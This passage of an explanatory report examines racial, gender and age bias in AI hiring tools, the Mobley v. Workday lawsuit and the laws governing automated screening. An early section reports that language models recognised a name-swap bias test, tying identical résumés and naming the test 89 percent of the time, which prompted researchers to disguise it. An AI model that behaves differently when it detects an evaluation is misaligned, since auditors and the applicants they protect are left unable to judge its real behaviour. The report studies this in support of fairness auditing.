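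To test hiring, the researchers put 40 names on each of 12 base résumés. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, decided whether to shortlist them, and ranked them in groups of four. The researchers ran similar tests for loans and emergency medical care. None of the 36 comparisons showed a significant racial or gender difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models rated Black candidates 0.05 points higher than white candidates and shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often. They shortlisted 56 percent of candidates overall.

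These results are reassuring because the experiment could have detected fairly small gaps. After adding more rankings, the researchers could rule out an average penalty in hiring larger than about a twentieth of a place. The candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, so the order of the list mattered at least as much as race.

The researchers also found that models often recognise a bias test. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. The ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. But auditors can learn little from this test because it always produces a tie.

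The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the four candidates résumés of different quality and rotating the names among the résumés. The models' responses then mentioned, unprompted, that it was a fairness test only 2 percent of the time, and the rankings still showed no significant racial gap.

This experiment does not contradict Karvonen and Marks's results. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, with no company description or demand for the top 10 percent, and the older models had also looked fair with simple prompts. Newer models may handle the extra details better, but this experiment did not test that.

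### Testing the prompt an employer will use

The pymetrics bias test could miss a problem if later applicants played the games differently from the test group. With a language model, the instructions can also differ from those tested. An employer can add a paragraph about its culture or ask for fewer candidates without changing the model, and the earlier test may no longer apply.

A useful test would copy the employer's process, including its prompt, job description, company information and cut-off. If the tool ranks candidates together, the auditor should also vary the order in which it sees them. The employer would need to repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the vendor changes the model. This is feasible because testing each of 500 résumés under two names takes only 1,000 requests.

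The auditor should also vary more than names. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice, signalling users' race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or direct statements. With names, the average answers for Black and white users were nearly the same. Dialect and direct statements often produced a gap, and in GPT-5.2's legal advice the direction of the gap depended on the signal. The researchers did not test hiring decisions, but many screening tools read cover letters or interview transcripts, which may still show an applicant's dialect after the employer has removed the name.

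## The Workday lawsuit and the laws on biased screening

No court has ruled on hiring for the jobs in the Stanford study. The closest American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants are suing Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, over its screening tools. The case could decide whether a vendor, as well as the employer, is liable for a tool's unequal effects. In nearly four years, the judge has decided much about who can sue and under which laws, but not whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone.

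### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and been rejected every time. One was a role at Hewlett Packard that he says matched the contract work he was already doing there. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

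Mobley infers from such timing that software rejected him. That is plausible, but the timing does not show that the software used AI. Software that applies a fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, can also send emails at night.

A hundred rejections are weak evidence of bias by themselves. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. But for someone who applies for popular jobs and has a 2 percent chance each time, the probability of getting no offers is about 13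 percent.

The complaint also alleges that Workday's screening incorporates pymetrics assessments through a feature called the Workday Assessment Connector, and that the connector learns which candidates an employer disfavours. Workday's lawyer told the court in 2025 that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI tools, but offered no evidence. If the lawyer is right, the model that scored an applicant through the connector would belong to pymetrics, not Workday.

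### The vendor as the employer's agent

Mobley sued under four federal laws: Title VII, separate laws on age and disability discrimination, and the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which he used to allege intentional race discrimination. Title VII and the age and disability laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was neither. Judge Rita Lin ruled on that argument in July 2024. At that stage, she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they made a plausible case.

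Lin reasoned that each of those three laws defines "employer" to include an employer's agent, and that a company becomes an agent when an employer gives it tasks employers traditionally do themselves. Those tasks include rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers gave it both tasks, so the claims could proceed.

Not every software company would qualify. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision. Lin distinguished Workday from such companies because its software allegedly recommends some candidates and rejects others using criteria the employer did not fully set.

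She also described a gap the law would have if vendors could not be agents. Suppose a vendor builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges without its customers' knowledge. The customers did not intend to discriminate, and the vendor would not count as an employer, so apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin rejected other parts of the complaint, leaving the disparate impact claim. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley found the jobs himself and Workday did not recruit him. She also ruled that he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley may ask to revive that claim if he finds evidence of intent.

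Mobley has not needed selection rates so far. Lin found a disparity plausible based on his unbroken run of rejections across many employers and his allegations about biased training data. Mobley would need far stronger evidence to win.

### The collective of applicants over 40

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and been "denied" a recommendation by its AI. Applicants count as denied if the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending that they be hired, and either the employer saw the result or Workday automatically rejected them.

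The definition is hard to apply to Workday's Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also return "pending" or "unable to score". A "low" label could count as a denied recommendation, but Lin left the two sides to work out whether "good" does. The Stanford team faced a similar problem with the pymetrics data and used a single cut-off at 0.5.

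Workday objected that nobody belonged in the collective, because its tools do not recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Workday's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and with the company's own description of the matching labels. The possible size of the group did not persuade her either. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform in the period, but that figure includes applications from people under 40 and from people its AI never scored.

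Workday also argued that the effects of some features would vary from one employer to another, so the applicants had too little in common to sue together. Lin replied that in almost every large disparate impact case, some parts of an organisation show a bigger effect than others, and some show none. Plaintiffs can still use overall statistics if a single policy produced the results. She cited a case in which Costco asked for a region-by-region analysis of promotions, but another judge preferred the national figures.

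Pooling results across jobs made the vendor look better in the pymetrics data. In a group lawsuit, however, the applicants want to pool the results, while the vendor wants to separate them by job. Both approaches can be right for different purposes. A pooled gap can show that a tool disadvantages a group overall, but an applicant challenging one job needs the figures for that job.

A national lawsuit against a vendor with results like those of pymetrics would be difficult because the pooled ratio for Black applicants, 0.90, passes the four-fifths rule. The plaintiffs could answer that the pooled gap is about 40 times what chance would typically produce in groups of that size, and that courts treat the rule only as a rule of thumb. The ratio would still help the vendor, though applicants for the 82 jobs that fail the rule might have strong cases of their own.

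Workday then tried to end the age claim by arguing that the federal age law lets only employees, not job applicants, sue over unintended effects. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. According to HR Dive (2026), Lin rejected it on March 6, 2026, relying partly on the EEOC's long-standing reading of the law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported. An appeals court could still side with Workday later.

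### Workday's bias tests and its customers' records

Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked to see those tests, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on May 29, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet.

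For this reason, the three lawyers, who work for a firm that defends employers, advise companies to run bias testing under legal counsel. The advice is sensible for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it means outsiders may never see the most informative tests. Workday can cite its testing without disclosing the results, whereas pymetrics published its averages and gave researchers its records.

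Beeler also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records. The customers' contracts allow Workday to release data under a court order, but she found that the contracts did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. She urged the two sides to work out the problem.

The plaintiffs won access to reports on the makeup of Workday's own workforce, because Workday hires with the same tools it sells. Those reports may help show what the company knew about possible disparities. They cannot be used to calculate a selection rate, because they do not include rejected applicants.

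### The California claims

In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. By then three more named plaintiffs had joined Mobley, and not all of them live in California. Workday argued that the state law could not apply to people outside California who were seeking jobs outside California. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs, trains and runs its tools at its California headquarters, and Lin held that this allegation was enough, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood.

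She also ruled that Workday's liability under the California law does not depend on its customers' liability. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an agent is directly liable for regulated work it does on an employer's behalf. If the ruling stands, many vendors based in California could face state-law claims from applicants across the country.

Lin let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, pursue a claim that the tools disadvantage people with physical disabilities. HR Dive reported that Hughes has asthma and survived cancer. The complaint alleges that software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The audits that New York City requires would not detect this, because they cover only race and sex.

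The judge dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because a plaintiff had added it without asking permission. The dismissal was procedural, and the judge did not rule on how the tools treat Asian applicants.

### Workday's defence and the position in December 2026

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked for permission to sue as a class. They had earlier sought a six-month extension, blaming late and incomplete records from Workday, according to a January order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). A class would normally include everyone who fits its definition, while each person has to sign up to join a collective. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability.

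Workday responded on November 10 with a brief opposing the classes and a motion to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that its customers switch its features on or off, configure them, and decide whom to reject, and that a court could therefore judge its role only job by job.

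The brief lists three disputed features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. The list does not include the connector that allegedly brought in pymetrics. Workday says two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data. It acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought the hiring-software firm HiredScore in 2024.

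This objection to pooling is stronger than the one Lin rejected in 2025, because plaintiffs can more easily justify combining employers that used the same matching tool than combining three products with different purposes. They could respond by dividing the classes by feature.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. The court record may lack that evidence, but the AI could still have scored them. Employers hold many of the relevant records, and the plaintiffs have struggled to get them. But plaintiffs must prove their case, and a missing record does not count in their favour.

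Workday says publicly that its tools look only at job qualifications and "are not trained to use — or even identify" traits such as race, age or disability. This is relevant to a claim of intentional discrimination, but it does not rebut a disparate impact claim, since the pymetrics models also never received an applicant's race and still disadvantaged applicants by race.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
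|---|---|
| Can a screening vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes, if the plaintiffs prove what they allege |
| Is Workday an employment agency? | No |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Claim dismissed, but evidence of intent could revive it |
| Can applicants bring age claims without proving intent? | Yes in this court, though two appeals courts elsewhere disagree |
| Does California law protect applicants in other states? | Yes, on the facts alleged |
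| Do Workday's tools disadvantage any protected group? | Undecided |
| Can the applicants sue as a group? | Undecided, with a hearing on March 9, 2027 |

### The evidence a court would need from individual jobs

To test Workday's tools as the Stanford team tested pymetrics, the plaintiffs would need to know which features the employer had switched on for each job, how those features scored every applicant, and each applicant's race, sex and age. They would also need to know what the recruiter saw and whom the employer interviewed.

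The last two items matter because of a dispute about causation. Suppose 500 people under 40 and 500 over 40 apply for a job, and the tool labels 60 percent of the younger group and 40 percent of the older group a good match. If the recruiter interviews 20 percent of the good matches and 2 percent of everyone else, 64 younger people and 46 older people get interviews, so the older group's interview rate is 0.72 times the younger group's. If the recruiter ignores the labels and interviews one in ten applicants at random, about 50 people from each group get interviews. The labels are equally skewed in both cases, but they reduce the number of older applicants interviewed only in the first.

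Lin has said the central question is whether the recommendations themselves have an unequal effect, however much weight each employer gives them. On that view, both recruiters are using a tool that affects applicants unequally. She also noted that applicants who want the court to stop a practice need to show only that it kept them from competing on equal terms and that they intend to apply through Workday again. To claim money, they would have to show more, and their qualifications might then matter. Workday wants the court to look at final rejections, which also depend on its customers' choices.

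The biggest weakness in the plaintiffs' case so far is the lack of age data. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records they obtained do not include it, and the expert would not give an opinion on causation. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation year could stand in for age when notifying applicants. It is less suitable for measuring a disparity, because older applicants often leave graduation dates off their résumés, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

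Workday says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any argument based on how often the plaintiffs failed. But almost all applicants are turned down or ignored most of the time, so the plaintiffs' record would look much the same with or without a biased tool. A better test would compare older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it turned on a feature. If the impact ratio for interviews fell from 0.90 to 0.75 for similar jobs, the feature would be a likely cause.

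### How vendors and employers may share liability

Sarah Bana told Dunham that it probably depends on the vendor, but that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". She is right about the hiring firm. An employer remains responsible for its hiring when it gives part of the work to someone else, and it can be liable for a tool's unequal effects without knowing about them. A lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) also warned employers that they can be liable for vendors' mistakes.

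The second half does not fit Lin's rulings. She has held that a vendor can be liable as an agent under federal law and directly liable under California law. Mobley sued only Workday, not the companies that rejected him. However, Lin's rulings concern allegations and come from one trial court. If Workday proves its defence that its customers make the decisions, Bana's description will be more accurate, and the customers will be left with the liability.

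A pymetrics model is more like Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, than like a spreadsheet. The employer picked the high performers, but pymetrics's software determined which ways of playing its games earned a high score. A court that followed Lin's reasoning could hold both the employer and pymetrics responsible when a job has an impact ratio of 0.55, though no court has considered the question.

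An employer can require its vendor by contract to cover the cost of a discrimination claim. Applicants can still sue the employer, though, and the contract is worth little if the vendor cannot pay. A contractual right to see the results for each job may be more useful, since the employer could then stop using a biased model before many people had applied.

### Federal enforcement and private lawsuits

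The EEOC would once have been the obvious agency to act on findings like Stanford's. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the agency had supported Mobley earlier in the case. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and gave the Attorney General and the EEOC's chair 45 days to review pending investigations and lawsuits.

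In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close, by the end of that month, complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The workers and applicants could still sue on their own. Someone rejected by a hiring algorithm mainly loses the EEOC's help in investigating. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, but a private plaintiff usually gets them only after a judge has let the case proceed. Mobley needed 17 months to reach that point, and he is still seeking applicant data.

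Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue under it unless Congress changes the law or the Supreme Court strikes it down. They must first complain to the EEOC, usually within 180 days of the rejection, or 300 days where a state agency enforces a similar law. The Stanford data end in December 2022, so applicants to the 82 failing jobs have almost certainly missed the deadline, but people rejected by the same models more recently may still have time.

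Someone rejected for a single job would also struggle to get as far as Mobley did. Lin relied on Mobley's many rejections and distinguished an earlier case in which the plaintiff could point only to his own dismissal. Most people in the pymetrics data applied to just one position. They would need outside evidence that the tool disadvantaged people like them at that job, while a pooled audit would give the employer a passing figure to cite. Publishing results by position would therefore help regulators and also applicants who sue.

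The cost of a statistical expert is another obstacle. Title VII allows back pay in disparate impact cases but not damages for distress or punitive damages, so one rejected applicant may have too little at stake to justify the expense. The March hearing on group claims is therefore especially important.

### State laws

State agencies and courts can act without the EEOC. None of the three state laws below requires an employer to calculate an impact ratio for each position.

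| Law | What it requires | Level of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | No unjustified unequal effects | No routine audit; the 1978 Guidelines examine individual jobs |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A published audit every year | Pooled data allowed |
| California's employment regulations | No unjustified unequal effects; employers must keep records | No required test |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | No discriminatory effects from AI; notice to applicants | No required test |
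| Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed | Reasonable care and yearly impact assessments | No set calculation or level |
| EU AI Act | Risk management and checks for bias in data | No set calculation or level |

California's regulations on automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to these tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. Testing is voluntary, but a court may consider whether a company tested for bias, how recently and thoroughly it did so, and how it responded to the results. An audit that pools results across jobs would presumably be a weak defence if the tool fails when tested on the job in question alone. State lawmakers were considering bills that would require both employers and developers to test the tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of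 Racial Bias* (2026).

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. Employers may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and they must tell applicants that they are using AI. Under a separate Illinois law, employers that rely only on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to meet in person must report the race and ethnicity of the people who did and did not advance. Those reports contain the data for calculating an impact ratio, but the video law would not cover a game-based tool.

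Colorado's law is the least settled. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 and later delayed its start from February to the end of June 2026. In March 2026, HR Dive said it requires employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI. Employers would need to confirm the current text and start date before relying on that description. That duty could lead a careful employer to test for bias in each large job, but the 2024 text does not require this.

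### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its developer must manage risks, document how it works, and check its training and test data for likely bias. An employer that uses the software must monitor its performance, assign trained people to oversee it, and tell applicants about it. The Act can apply to an American vendor if an employer uses the tool's results in the EU.

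The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and does not specify whether to test for bias by job. A vendor could check one large dataset, as pymetrics did with its bias group, and still miss a gap that appears only among applicants to a particular job. Under strict conditions, the Act lets developers process sensitive information such as ethnic origin when they need it to detect and correct bias. This could make testing easier in countries where employers rarely collect such data.

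These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, the date that Bommasani and colleagues and much of the press give. That date was already in doubt when the study appeared. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing the rules for hiring systems to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The change needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so a company that hires in the EU should check the version of the Act in force.
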